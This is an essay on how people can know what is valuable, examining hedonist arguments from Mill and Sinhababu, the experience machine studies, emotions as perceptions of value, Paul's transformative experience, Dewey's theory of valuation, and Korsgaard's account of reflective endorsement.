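A woman with a bad toothache doesn't seem to need to check that her moral sense is healthy before judging that her pain is bad, and hardly anyone would disagree with her. Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, often start from cases like hers. If people can tell that pleasure is good and pain bad just by feeling them, then experience is both the ground of value and the evidence for it.

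### Mill's proof

The most famous argument of this kind is also one of the most criticised. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, a short book of 1863, admits that nobody can prove claims about ultimate ends in the ordinary sense. He then compares them with claims about what people can see and hear. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the "sole evidence" that something is desirable is that people desire it. By happiness he means pleasure and the absence of pain, and his argument has three steps:

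1. Each person desires their own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person.
2. So the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together.
3. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and its parts, so nothing else is desirable as an end.

G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, objected in 1903 that the comparison with sight depends on an ambiguity. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worthy of desire. That people desire cigarettes shows that cigarettes can be desired, but does not settle whether they are worth desiring.

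Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, defends Mill on this point. A tomato's looking red is evidence that it is red, even though "red" doesn't mean "looks red to someone". On Sayre-McCord's reading, to want something is partly for it to appear good, and this appearance is evidence that it is good, though other evidence could outweigh it. This reading fits Mill's wording and removes the ambiguity. However, people can use photographs and instruments to check whether a tomato is as red as it looks, but if desire is the only evidence about what is desirable, they can correct a desire only by consulting other desires.

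The second step looks like a mistaken move from "each" to "all". If each guest at a dinner enjoys their own dish, it doesn't follow that the group enjoys all the dishes. Mill explained in an 1868 letter that he meant only that if one person's happiness is a good, and another's is too, the sum must also be a good. That is reasonable if each person's happiness is simply good, but the first step showed only that it is good *to* that person.

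Mill himself raises an objection to the third step, which is that people desire virtue and money for their own sake. He answers that money originally has no more appeal than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want it for what it buys, then come to enjoy having it, and so it becomes part of their happiness. Sayre-McCord calls his own defence of the proof only "more than half-hearted", and he doesn't accept this psychology. It is hard to see how Mill could know that someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend would have wanted to keep it only if the idea pleased her.

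### Judges who have known both pleasures

Mill has a way of correcting desires. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he would ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even though it brings more discontent, it is also higher in quality. Mill thinks such judges favour pleasures that exercise the intellect, imagination and moral feelings. He would settle disagreements by majority. He also thinks the only way to find out which of two pains is worse is to ask people who have felt both.

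Many people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower, which is an obvious difficulty for Mill's test. Mill replies that some of them are giving in to temptation and that others have lost the capacity for higher pleasures through disuse. His reply is believable for someone who used to read poetry and is now too tired after work. But Mill could disqualify any judge this way, so he needs independent evidence that the capacity is gone. Mara knows both novels and videos, but we can't tell from Mill's test whether her choices or her morning ratings count as her verdict.

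Mill also suggests that a sense of dignity helps explain why an intelligent person would refuse to become a contented fool. If so, the judges are responding to something besides how pleasant each life feels, which makes their preference questionable evidence for hedonism.

### The epistemic argument for hedonism

A more recent argument does not rely on what people desire. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, starts from moral disagreement and asks which moral beliefs could survive it. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

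1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread, so moral error is widespread.
3. Where error about a topic is widespread, people should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
4. Introspecting what an experience is like is a reliable process, and it reveals that pleasure is good and displeasure bad.
5. No other reliable process reveals that anything is good or bad.
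6. So people should keep the belief that pleasure is good and displeasure bad, along with whatever follows from it, and give up their other moral beliefs.

Sinhababu illustrates moral disagreement with the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks people often choose their factual beliefs to suit their morals, so disagreement about facts may not be the source of most moral disputes. Those who feel justified in eating meat, for instance, easily believe that the animals don't suffer much.

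He defends the fifth premise by arguing that intuition and emotion produced most people's moral beliefs, and so must have produced much of the error. Adjusting principles and particular verdicts until they fit together doesn't help, because this starts from the same beliefs. Analysing concepts is reliable, but it only relates moral concepts to one another and cannot establish that anything is good.

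Introspection is supposed to be different. Just as someone looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright, someone enjoying a meal can notice that her experience is good. Sinhababu occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, but eating or drinking something pleasant convinces him again. He adds that evolution would have favoured accurate introspection, because creatures unable to tell what they were experiencing would have been less likely to survive. He claims to have shown that nobody is entitled to believe that justice or friendship has value of its own, but not that they have none.

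The first premise excludes sentimentalists such as Blackburn, who treat moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes, and Sinhababu sets their views aside. He admits that he cannot say precisely how much disagreement is too much.

Nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is usually good, so the step from there to hedonism depends mostly on the fifth premise, which may also undermine the fourth. Sinhababu thinks that moral intuition consists of feelings such as delight and disgust, which lead people to call things good or bad. He attributes the belief that sexual pleasure is bad to disgust or guilt rather than introspection. But a person who enjoys a meal is usually also glad to be enjoying it, and her gladness could lead her to call the enjoyment good by the same process he rejects as unreliable. He would need to show that introspection alone produced the belief.

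### How much introspection can tell

The philosopher Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people are often wrong about their current experience, even when they attend to it. For example, most people think they see a wide area in clear detail. If they look straight ahead while slowly moving a playing card in from the side, they are surprised at how close to the centre it must come before they can read it. Schwitzgebel also describes sincerely denying that he is angry about doing the dishes when his wife can see the anger in his face.

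Sinhababu replies that most such mistakes come from reasoning about what one is probably experiencing, not from introspection. This is hard to assess, because people who make these mistakes can't always tell whether they are introspecting or reasoning. His stronger point is that Schwitzgebel concedes that people can reliably tell when they are in serious pain.

The argument requires more than knowing that a toothache hurts. Two people with the same toothache could agree completely about how it feels, while one thinks its badness is part of the feeling and the other thinks it is bad because they want it to stop. Schwitzgebel's doubts are most convincing on subtle questions about experience like this one.

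In *The Feeling of Value* (2016), Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that goodness and badness are themselves felt qualities. She holds that people get their concept of goodness from pleasant experiences, much as they get their concept of red from seeing red things, and that other things are good only because they lead to such experiences. This would explain why it seems absurd to ask someone in agony for evidence that agony is bad. But people who know what enjoyment feels like can still wonder whether a bully's enjoyment of humiliating a child is good at all. Rawlette can reply that it is good in itself but far outweighed by the child's misery. Many people would say instead that the bully's enjoyment makes things worse, and she has to explain their reaction as something other than a perception of value.

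Carlsmith (2022), in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, objects to the whole strategy of appealing to direct acquaintance with pleasure to explain how people know it is good. If goodness is something beyond the natural qualities of pleasure, hedonists have the same trouble as everyone else in explaining how people detect it. If goodness is just pleasure, direct acquaintance with pleasure doesn't establish that the two are identical.

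Sinhababu takes the second option and compares discovering that goodness is pleasure to discovering that water is H2O. He proposes that "good" refers to whatever hope and delight represent accurately. These feelings are pleasant, and on his theory they accurately represent things that are pleasant too, just as feeling sad for a sad friend accurately represents her mood. It follows that if a war increased the total amount of pleasure, as would rarely happen, delight would be the accurate response. Sinhababu leaves the defence of this theory for another occasion and says that it does not connect moral concepts with reasons or motivation. So even if pleasure is good, a further argument is needed to show that its goodness has any authority over what people do.

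#### Whether pleasures have anything in common

The pleasures of a massage, a joke and a friend's promotion do not feel much alike. Fred Feldman, a philosopher who defends a different form of hedonism, thinks they have almost nothing in common as feelings and that pleasure is basically an attitude people take towards things. Sinhababu answers, following Roger Crisp, that they all share the quality of feeling good, just as a lemon and a clear sky both look bright even though they look very different.

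If the comparison fails, Sinhababu would accept several kinds of pleasure, each with its own kind of goodness. Pleasures would still be good, but their value would be much harder to add up. Someone choosing between a massage and an evening with a friend would need to know how much of one kind of goodness is worth a given amount of the other, and it isn't clear that she could learn this by introspecting on either experience. If Feldman is instead right that an experience is pleasant because the person has a favourable attitude towards it, its value may depend on that attitude and not on how it feels.

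#### Good for me and good for anyone to promote

Sinhababu argues that introspection can tell us about the value of other people's pleasure and pain, even though we can introspect only our own, because an experience exactly like mine must have the same intrinsic properties as mine. If my experience of yellow is bright, so is yours, and if my pleasure is good, so is yours. He concludes that introspection favours a hedonism that counts everyone's pleasure over one that counts only one's own.

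An egoist can accept the comparison but reject the conclusion by saying that her pain is bad for her and yours is bad for you in exactly the same way, but that this gives her no reason to relieve yours. C. D. Broad similarly argued against Moore that someone might agree that other people's happiness is just as valuable as his own and still hold that his only direct obligation is to produce his own. Mill's proof has the same gap between its first and second steps.

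Sayre-McCord suggests how Mill might have moved from the value each person places on her own happiness to the value of everyone's. Someone may want a piece of cake for herself because she sees the cake as good. If people see happiness this way, they each treat it as good whoever has it, and so have the same grounds for valuing other people's. The suggestion is attractive for pain too, since what seems bad to a woman with a toothache is the pain, and its being hers is perhaps only the reason she notices it. But the argument depends on exactly what people's desires and sensations present to them as good or bad. A determined egoist will say that what seems bad to her is that *she* is in pain, and neither side can easily show that the other has introspected badly. Derek Parfit, who thought that everyone has reason to avoid agony, based this claim on reason rather than introspection.

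### The experience machine

Even if hedonists are right that pleasure is good, other things may be good as well. Robert Nozick tested this in 1974 with a thought experiment about a machine that can give a person any experience she likes. Neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank. In his 1989 version, she enters for life and forgets having done so, and everybody else can plug in too, so nobody needs her outside. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this to show that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

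Reality isn't necessarily good for people just because they care about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore presents Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because it really is valuable.

People's refusal to enter the experience machine is a bigger problem for Mill than for Sinhababu. Mill counts desire as the only evidence of what is desirable, and people who refuse the machine seem to desire real friends and real achievements. He could say that these are parts of their happiness, but the machine would supply all the same pleasures. Sinhababu treats the refusal as another product of unreliable intuition. He predicts that hedonism will feel wrong even to people who accept it, just as an optical illusion persists after people learn that it is an illusion.

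#### Reversing the starting point

People may also refuse because they prefer to keep what they have. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites experiments in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10% swapped when given the chance, though random assignment should have left many with the gift they liked less.

Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation by reversing Nozick's case. He asked undergraduates whether they would want to be unplugged if they learned that their whole life had been a simulation. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real life, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether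 or not it is real.

Each group had only 24 students, and De Brigard did not test Nozick's own scenario. His reversal also makes the machine the status quo, so it can't show what people would choose with no attachment to either side. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove that attachment. He asked first-year students about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. About 55% thought the machine would be best for Boris. In Nozick's original case, only 16% of 79 students would have plugged in.

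The status quo explains only part of this difference. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes the rise of about 40 percentage points to three changes. Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, such as doubts about whether the machine would work, accounts for 16 points. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounts for 12, and giving the stranger a past divided between the two worlds accounts for another 12. In an earlier run of the experiment, that last change raised support for the machine by a similar amount, from 48% to 60%.

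#### Holding pleasure equal

Boris would also have a much more enjoyable life in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone could therefore recommend the machine while thinking that reality also matters, but less than a great deal of pleasure. When Rowland told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 said he should choose the real life.

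The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, and that Boris lost no pleasure by living in reality, so even someone almost certain of hedonism would choose reality in case hedonism was false. But Rowland asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 thought that the choice made no difference, and most indicated that reality matters in itself. This is fairly good evidence that people value something besides how life feels, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

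In one of Weijers's later surveys, 42% of 140 Americans sampled online thought it best for themselves to accept a permanent place in an experience machine. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, leaving only enhanced imitations of them for company. Of this group, 68% thought it best to accept. Much of what people want from reality may therefore be the actual people they love. This doesn't support hedonism, because the imitations would feel at least as good.

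Hedonists can still question whether such reactions are evidence of value. Rawlette, writing as Sharon Hewitt in 2009, argued that people cannot see where their judgements about the machine come from, and may not find out even by thinking harder. Her argument is a fair reason for caution about the 73 people who chose a real life for Boris. It also applies to someone who tastes something pleasant and feels sure that her pleasure is good, unless hedonists can show that her certainty comes from the pleasure itself.

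## What can be learned about value only by living through it

People may need experience to find out what is valuable, whatever it is that makes it valuable. A hiker's fear on a narrow ridge, for example, may be her first evidence that the ridge is dangerous.

### Emotions as perceptions of value

In *Emotion and Perception*, Tappolet (2016) develops her view that emotions are perceptions of value. When a huge dog runs at someone, her fear makes her aware that it is fearsome, much as her eyes make her aware that a poppy is blue. To be fearsome is to merit fear, not just to cause it. She claims that fearing the dog gives a person some justification for believing that it is fearsome, though other evidence can outweigh it.

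Her argument rests on similarities between emotions and the senses. People can't decide to feel afraid any more than they can decide to see snow as orange. Things in the world usually cause both emotions and perceptions, and both can misrepresent those things. Emotions also come in degrees, which can fit their objects or not. Intense fear fits a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. Emotions and perceptions can also persist when a person knows better. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. The only survivor of an avalanche may go on feeling guilty although she believes she has no reason to.

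Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, explains conflicts between emotion and judgement by distinguishing how things appear to a person from what the person accepts. Someone who meets a snake on a woodland path may fear it while suspecting that it is a harmless slow worm. Döring also thinks that emotions explain how judgements about value move people. Two friends at a zoo agree that a gorilla is dangerous, but only one is afraid, because the other trusts the bars. Then the calm friend notices that the cage door is open. He could still describe the gorilla in the same words, but he now feels the danger and is ready to act. If Döring is right, this friend's fear both represents the world and moves him, which Hume thought no passion could do.

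It is less clear that the fear teaches him anything, since he learned he was in danger by seeing the open door. Michael Brady, a critic of the theory, makes a related objection. If someone asks why you think the poppies are blue, you can normally just answer that you see them. But saying that you admire Sarah doesn't explain why you find her admirable, because you will then be asked why you admire her. A good answer would mention her courage or her work. Critics conclude that such things are the real evidence and that the admiration is only a proxy for them.

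Tappolet replies that this difference comes from the nature of value, not of emotion. A dog is fearsome because of other features, such as sharp teeth and a short temper, so people can always ask which features those are. This explains why people ask, but it doesn't show that fear adds any evidence once someone knows about the teeth and temper. Vahid (2025), in *The perceptual model*, answers the critics by distinguishing the reasons that exist from the reasons a person has. This distinction seems most helpful when people can't list the relevant features. A woman walking home at night may judge that there is nothing to be afraid of and feel afraid anyway, perhaps because she has half-noticed how a man behind her is moving. Her fear may then be her only way of having that evidence.

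How far someone should trust a fear depends on how often such fears have been right. Tappolet concedes that emotions misfire "more often than not", so she doesn't base her theory on their reliability. People can at least check their fears of physical danger against what happened next. They can't check shame or admiration this way, because no later event would prove an act shameful to someone who felt no shame.

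#### Fear against better judgement

Brady also points out that people call it irrational to fear a house spider that one judges harmless, but nobody says the same of continuing to see the two lines as unequal. Tappolet answers that people can retrain their emotions over time, but not their eyes. Calling the fear irrational suggests that something is wrong with the disposition behind it and that the person should do something about it.

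Milona, in *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion*, argues that some fears of this kind deserve no criticism. A man steps onto a glass walkway over a cliff and is terrified, though he knows it is safe. His fear comes from a disposition that is nearly always right about cliffs but misleads him in this unusual setting, just as healthy hearing makes a ventriloquist's puppet seem to talk. This reply fits well with the earlier one, because the spider-hater's fear comes from an unreliable disposition.

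But Tappolet's reply also raises a problem, because if upbringing can shape emotions, it can shape them badly. Someone whose parents taught her to find a lower caste disgusting will feel that disgust as immediately as she sees colours. She then faces Hutcheson's problem of telling a healthy moral sense from a sickly one, which she can't solve by consulting her disgust again.

### Choosing an experience one has never had

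Even if our emotions detected value perfectly, we could not use them to judge something we had not yet experienced. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, thinks people are in this position when they make some of their biggest decisions. In Paul (2019), *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, she imagines that Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted, and they say you would have to become one to understand.

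Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person in two ways. It teaches her what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and it changes what she cares about most. Paul's main real example is having a first child. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs a value for each possible outcome of each option.
2. The value to her of becoming a parent depends largely on what it would be like for her.
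3. She can't know what it would be like until she is a parent.
4. So she can't assign the value, and can't work out which option is better.

Suppose that Mara is deciding whether to have a child, and scores possible lives from 0 to 100.

| Option | Outcome | Probability | Value to Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child | She is contented | 0.7 | 60 |
| No child | She is lonely | 0.3 | 30 |
| Child | Parenthood goes smoothly | 0.8 | **missing** |
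| Child | Parenthood is a struggle | 0.2 | **missing** |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. For having no child, that is (0.7 × 60) + (0.3 × 30) = 51. For having a child, it is (0.8 × ?) + (0.2 × ?). If the missing values are 80 and 20, the total is 68, which is more than 51, so Mara should have a child. If they are 50 and 10, the total is 42, so she shouldn't.

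The argument depends on people consulting such values when they deliberate. Villiger (2024) notes in *Transformative Experience* that the problem doesn't arise for economists who treat values as a summary of a person's consistent choices. That is true, but Mara hasn't chosen yet, so it doesn't help her.

### Whether other people can supply the missing value

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, deny that not knowing what an experience is like means not knowing its value. They imagine a funfair with a "Mystery Closet" that offers an experience new to almost everyone who enters. Thousands of customers have gone in, and all say they greatly valued the experience. Someone who has never been inside can't know what it is like, but she can reasonably expect to value it. Similarly, people who have never suffered torture know enough to refuse it.

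Most testimony is more mixed. If half of those who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Dougherty and colleagues say a newcomer should give each reaction a probability of 0.5. Pettigrew, who has also defended this approach, calls it the "Fine-Graining Response" because it divides the unknown outcome into several outcomes with known values. Suppose three-quarters of parents whose lives went smoothly rate their lives at 70, the rest of that group rate theirs at 40, and parents who struggled rate theirs at 20. Mara can enter the first group's average, 62.5, and the second group's 20 in the table, which makes the expected value of having a child 54, slightly better than 51.

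That result depends on whether Mara resembles the parents who gave the ratings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Sarah Moss's example of a woman who hears that half of mothers found childbirth miraculous. She can't simply apply that 50% to herself if the figure is only 10% among mothers who declined an epidural and she plans to decline one or hasn't decided. Mara may not know which of her traits matter for the comparison, and if only half of the parents like her would give a 70, the total falls to 48 and the recommendation reverses.

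Elizabeth Harman suggests that people can also learn from similar experiences, such as helping to bring up a much younger sibling. Paul answers that someone who learned enough this way has already been through the transformation, so parenthood would not transform her. This preserves the claim that nobody can know in advance what a transformative experience is like, but it leaves open how many real decisions involve one.

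Villiger reports a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This weakens the idea that it is uniquely hard to know in advance how a transformative choice will feel, though people may still predict both kinds of outcome badly.

Paul's main objection to relying on testimony is about authenticity. She thinks Mara should weigh what other parents tell her, but if Mara lets their ratings decide, she isn't choosing by imagining her own life and finding it worth living. Paul makes an exception where science can predict the value of an experience very accurately, as with the long-term effects of heroin. This exception suggests that poor data are much of the problem. A patient who picks a treatment because it helped nearly everyone with her condition is still making her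 own choice. But when the evidence is as mixed as it is about parenthood, Mara has more reason to resist being treated as an average case.

A choice can sometimes be rational even if the person making it can't know beforehand how valuable the outcome will be to her. Rachel McKinnon points out that many trans people are severely depressed before they transition. A person in that position may not know what life afterwards will be like, but she knows that staying as she is would be terrible, and this can be enough to make transition the rational choice.

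### When the experience changes the standard

Even with accurate testimony, Mara would face a second problem, because parenthood may change what she values. Suppose life with a child would score 40 by her present values and 90 by the values she would have as a parent, while a childless life would score 51 by either. Her present values would then favour staying childless, even though she would favour having a child once she was a parent. The same problem arises with the vampires, who may be happy because being a vampire is wonderful or because Dracula's bite made them like drinking blood.

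Pettigrew proposes that a person should combine the values of her past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If Mara considers only the two sets of values above, having a child scores higher unless she gives her present values more than 78% of the weight. Paul objects that this treats her future self like another person whose interests she must balance against her own. The proposal also requires the two selves to use the same scale, so that a parent's 90 means the same as a childless woman's 90. Even if they can be put on the same scale, the result depends on the weights, and the calculation doesn't determine which weights Mara should use.

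A higher-order preference, a preference about what to want, might settle the matter. Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and expects that wealth may make him abandon his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think he no longer exists. He prefers not to acquire a rich man's preferences, and it makes sense for him to act on that now, for example by arranging to give the money away. Mara might similarly want to become someone who puts a child first.

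Such preferences are useful because they apply directly to the change, and people can have them without knowing exactly how their later life will feel. But they don't automatically have authority over the preferences they are about. Mara's wish to become a devoted parent may rest on a false idea of devotion, and the experience could change that wish too. The Russian's case is convincing mainly because we suspect that money would corrupt his judgement. If he expected to give up his ideals after learning what they had done to other people, we might want his later values to prevail.

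#### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's own solution is to base the choice on whether Mara wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she would become, since she can't compare how good the two lives would feel. She can rationally choose to have a child if she values that discovery, whether it proves pleasant or painful, and rationally decline if she doesn't.

Villiger collects three objections from Paul's critics. If the unknown quality of parenthood could outweigh every other consideration, it could outweigh the value of discovery too. If the value of discovery depends on how the discovery feels, Mara can't know it beforehand either. Someone choosing between two transformative options, such as emigrating and joining the army, would discover something either way.

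Paul's proposal fits some good decisions, such as a student spending a year abroad because she wants to see what it does to her. That is a less attractive reason to have a child, whose life shouldn't depend on a parent's curiosity. According to Villiger, Kauppinen thinks such choices should instead rest on something objectively valuable that builds on a person's past efforts and fits her commitments. Mara could then decide partly by considering what she could give a child, which she can judge without knowing how parenthood feels. She would still have a reason to care how it feels, since she would live with it for decades.

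### Dewey on prizing and appraising

In Paul's puzzle, a person is supposed to have her values ready before she acts. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought that people work out much of what is valuable by acting. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he distinguishes two senses of "valuing". To prize something is to hold it dear, as a father does when he looks after his child. To appraise something is to judge its worth by considering what it takes to get it and what it leads to.

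Dewey borrows a comic story from the essayist Charles Lamb. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners burn their fingers on the meat, lick them, and discover that roast pork is delicious. From then on, whenever they want pork, they shut some pigs in a house and set fire to it. Their enjoyment is real, and they could not have learned how pork tastes by reasoning. Their mistake is to prize the meal without appraising it in light of the means they use to get it. Dewey argues that their practice would not be absurd if the value of an end were independent of the means to it.

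For Dewey, a desire is something like a hypothesis. A tired office worker wants to move to the country because he thinks it would cure his exhaustion. He rents a cottage for the winter and finds that he sleeps well but is lonely. He had to feel the loneliness, but he can't tell from the feeling alone whether to go home, join a choir, or conclude that his job was the problem all along. He has to think about that and then test his answer by living with it, so experience and reason correct each other and neither is the final authority.

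Dewey's account describes well how sensible people revise their aims, but it doesn't explain what makes a result count as a success. Dewey answers that people judge a result by whether it resolves the trouble that prompted the desire, and by what new troubles it brings. By the first test, a plantation owner who was short of labour succeeded when he bought more slaves. Dewey can reply that the slaves' suffering is a consequence that an honest appraisal must include. That seems right, but the owner's experience of solving his problem doesn't show why the slaves' suffering should count, so Dewey needs a further argument that it should.

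His method also works best when people can undo what they try. The office worker can give up the cottage, but Mara can't have a child temporarily. She could learn something by looking after a friend's baby for a week, though not how it feels to be the parent who stays after the week ends.

### When lived experience gives a speaker authority

People often appeal to their "lived experience" of illness, poverty or prejudice as a reason for others to accept what they say. If Paul is right, they are entitled to special authority about what such a life is like. There is also evidence that outsiders misjudge such lives. Villiger quotes Carel, Kidd and Pettigrew's observation that people with serious conditions, including paraplegia, kidney failure and cancer, consistently rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people do when imagining the same condition. A doctor or relative who assumes that such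 a life is miserable should therefore defer to the patient's report. But the ratings don't show that the illness does no harm. A contented patient can still have good reason to want a cure, and patients may use the rating scale differently from healthy people.

Listeners also make the opposite mistake of overestimating their ability to imagine what someone else is going through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nomy Arpaly's example of a depressed person whose family, for this reason, don't believe what she tells them about her depression.

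Having an experience doesn't guarantee that a person understands it. Elizabeth Barnes argues that disabled people can easily find the idea of being a "brave inspiration" in the culture around them, but not the idea of thriving in an unconventional body. Someone who has only the first idea may misdescribe her own life. Experience can also dull people's perception. A guard who has worked in a brutal prison for twenty years knows more about it than a visitor does, but may have stopped noticing what is wrong with it.

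A speaker has less authority the further her claims go beyond what she went through. A tenant who has been evicted knows what eviction did to her family, and she may have noticed harms that an economist left out, such as a child's change of school. She can't tell from her experience how typical her case is, or whether rent control would reduce evictions. Two soldiers from the same platoon may disagree about whether their war was justified. Both know what the fighting was like, so that knowledge can't settle their disagreement, which depends partly on what would have happened without the war.

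The tenant may also deserve a say in housing policy because it affects her home. This reason would hold even if she had misjudged the effects of rent control, since it doesn't depend on her knowing better than everyone else.

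## Reflection as the source of authority

Kantians hold that values get their authority from our capacity to step back from experience and decide what to think. Two soldiers from the same platoon, for example, have the same experience to draw on, but each still has to decide what to think of the war. Korsgaard defends the Kantian view in *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 Tanner Lectures at Cambridge.

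Her normative question, about what justifies morality's claims, is most pressing for someone who must either die or do something wrong. She sorts the answers that modern philosophers have given into four:

- Voluntarism. Obligations come from the commands of someone with legitimate authority, such as God or a sovereign. Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf held this view in the seventeenth century.
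- Realism. Moral claims bind people if they are true, and facts about what people ought to do make them true. Samuel Clarke, G. E. Moore and the contemporary philosopher Thomas Nagel are realists.
- Reflective endorsement. Morality comes from human nature, and it binds people if they find on reflection that they have reason to be glad of that nature. Korsgaard attributes this view to Hume and to Bernard Williams.
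- Autonomy. Moral laws are laws that a person's own will makes for itself, as Kant thought.

Korsgaard thinks voluntarists are right that an obligation is more than good advice. A philosophy professor can give any student excellent reasons to study logic, but she can require it only of students in her own department. But voluntarists have trouble explaining why anyone must obey the sovereign. If people owe obedience because they promised it, they must already have had an obligation to keep promises. If the sovereign's power to punish is enough to oblige them, as Hobbes thought, then a criminal who gets away with his crime has done nothing wrong.

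Realists end the questioning by saying that some actions simply are obligatory. Korsgaard objects that this helps only people who have no doubts. If the person facing death asks whether she really must give up her life, the realist can only answer yes.

### What Korsgaard takes from Hume

Korsgaard is more sympathetic to Hume, and she finds in his *Treatise* a defence of moral feeling that he never sets out explicitly. On her reading, a mental faculty has authority if people reach a favourable verdict when they use it to judge itself. Reasoning fails this test, because the more people reason about whether their reasoning is reliable, the less sure they become. The moral sense passes, because people who learn that it comes from sympathy approve of it more. It also passes when they judge it by self-interest, since Hume thinks virtue makes people happier.

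The test looks circular. Korsgaard takes her answer from Hutcheson, arguing that people can judge the moral sense only from a point of view they actually have, and that there is no point of view outside all of these. Still, creatures who enjoyed cruelty might approve of their own moral sense just as warmly.

Korsgaard worries mainly about people who have to act. In her example, a lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy it in secret. She knows she would hate herself for it, but she has read Hume and thinks she understands why. On his account, people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts tend to bring down a system that everyone needs, and destroying the will would not. Her disapproval now seems poorly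 grounded to her, and she would cure herself of it if she could.

She might conclude that she should do whatever is most useful. But she can ask why usefulness should move her any more than disapproval did, and Hume's theory gives her no reason to stop asking. Korsgaard concludes that people have to ask of each motive, as it arises, whether it is a reason to act, because approving of their moral feelings in general doesn't settle the matter. Kant thought that moral agents question their motives in this way.

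Korsgaard and Hume therefore agree that people do not detect values in the world, that morality comes from human nature, and that the test is approval on reflection. They disagree about whether that approval comes from feeling, as Hume thinks, or from the will acting on a principle, as Korsgaard thinks. A Humean can reply that someone who keeps reflecting on a question is only consulting calmer feelings. Korsgaard's description of how reflection ends makes this reply tempting, since she thinks that people who exclaim "Good!" at that point mean "I'm satisfied, I'm happy, I'm committed".

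### From a desire to a reason

Her own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can notice their desires and step back from them.
2. A person who has stepped back from a desire needs to decide whether it is a reason to act.
3. It is a reason if she endorses it on reflection.
4. Nothing outside her will can make this decision for her, so she must decide by a law that she gives herself.
5. Which law she gives herself depends on how she thinks of herself.
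6. However else she thinks of herself, she is human, and she must value her humanity if she is to value anything.

Suppose Mara has just finished a video and wants to watch another. Korsgaard thinks that an animal in her position would simply act on the desire, because it attends to the world and not to its own desires. Mara can notice that she wants another video. Once she does, the desire no longer settles what she will do, and she has to decide whether it is a reason to keep watching. For Korsgaard, to call the desire a reason is to say that it has passed reflection, not that Mara has discovered a special property in it.

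The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt had given a similar account in 1971, based on desires about desires. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug, but he also has a second-order desire not to be moved by his craving. Frankfurt calls someone a "wanton" if he has no preference about which of his desires moves him. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and that being about another desire doesn't explain why it should represent the person. The addict might also have a third-order desire to stop being so hard on himself.

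Korsgaard's theory avoids part of this problem because she thinks reflection ends in a commitment to a principle. If someone reflects and still follows each desire as it comes, he has adopted the principle that the desire of the moment is a reason. So she thinks a person can behave like a wanton but can't be one. This is plausible for people who are deliberating. But if the next video starts by itself and Mara lets it run without thinking about it, she hasn't endorsed anything, and her evening shows little about what she takes to be a reason.

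### Deciding and observing

Korsgaard's argument doesn't require people to know their own minds well. She says that people's knowledge of what they are thinking, feeling and wanting is no more certain than any other knowledge, though some philosophers have thought it always certain. When she calls the mind self-conscious, she means only that people can turn their attention to their desires and question them. Sinhababu's case for hedonism, by contrast, fails if people can't introspect reliably.

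An observer might describe Mara's choice as a contest that her strongest desire wins, and could forecast the result because she has watched videos on 80% of evenings. Mara could make the same forecast and might use it, for instance, as a reason to leave her tablet at work. But she would still have to decide what to do tonight. Korsgaard writes that when you deliberate, it is as if you were something "over and above all of your desires" that chooses among them. She is describing what deliberating is like, and doesn't take this to prove that a separate self exists.

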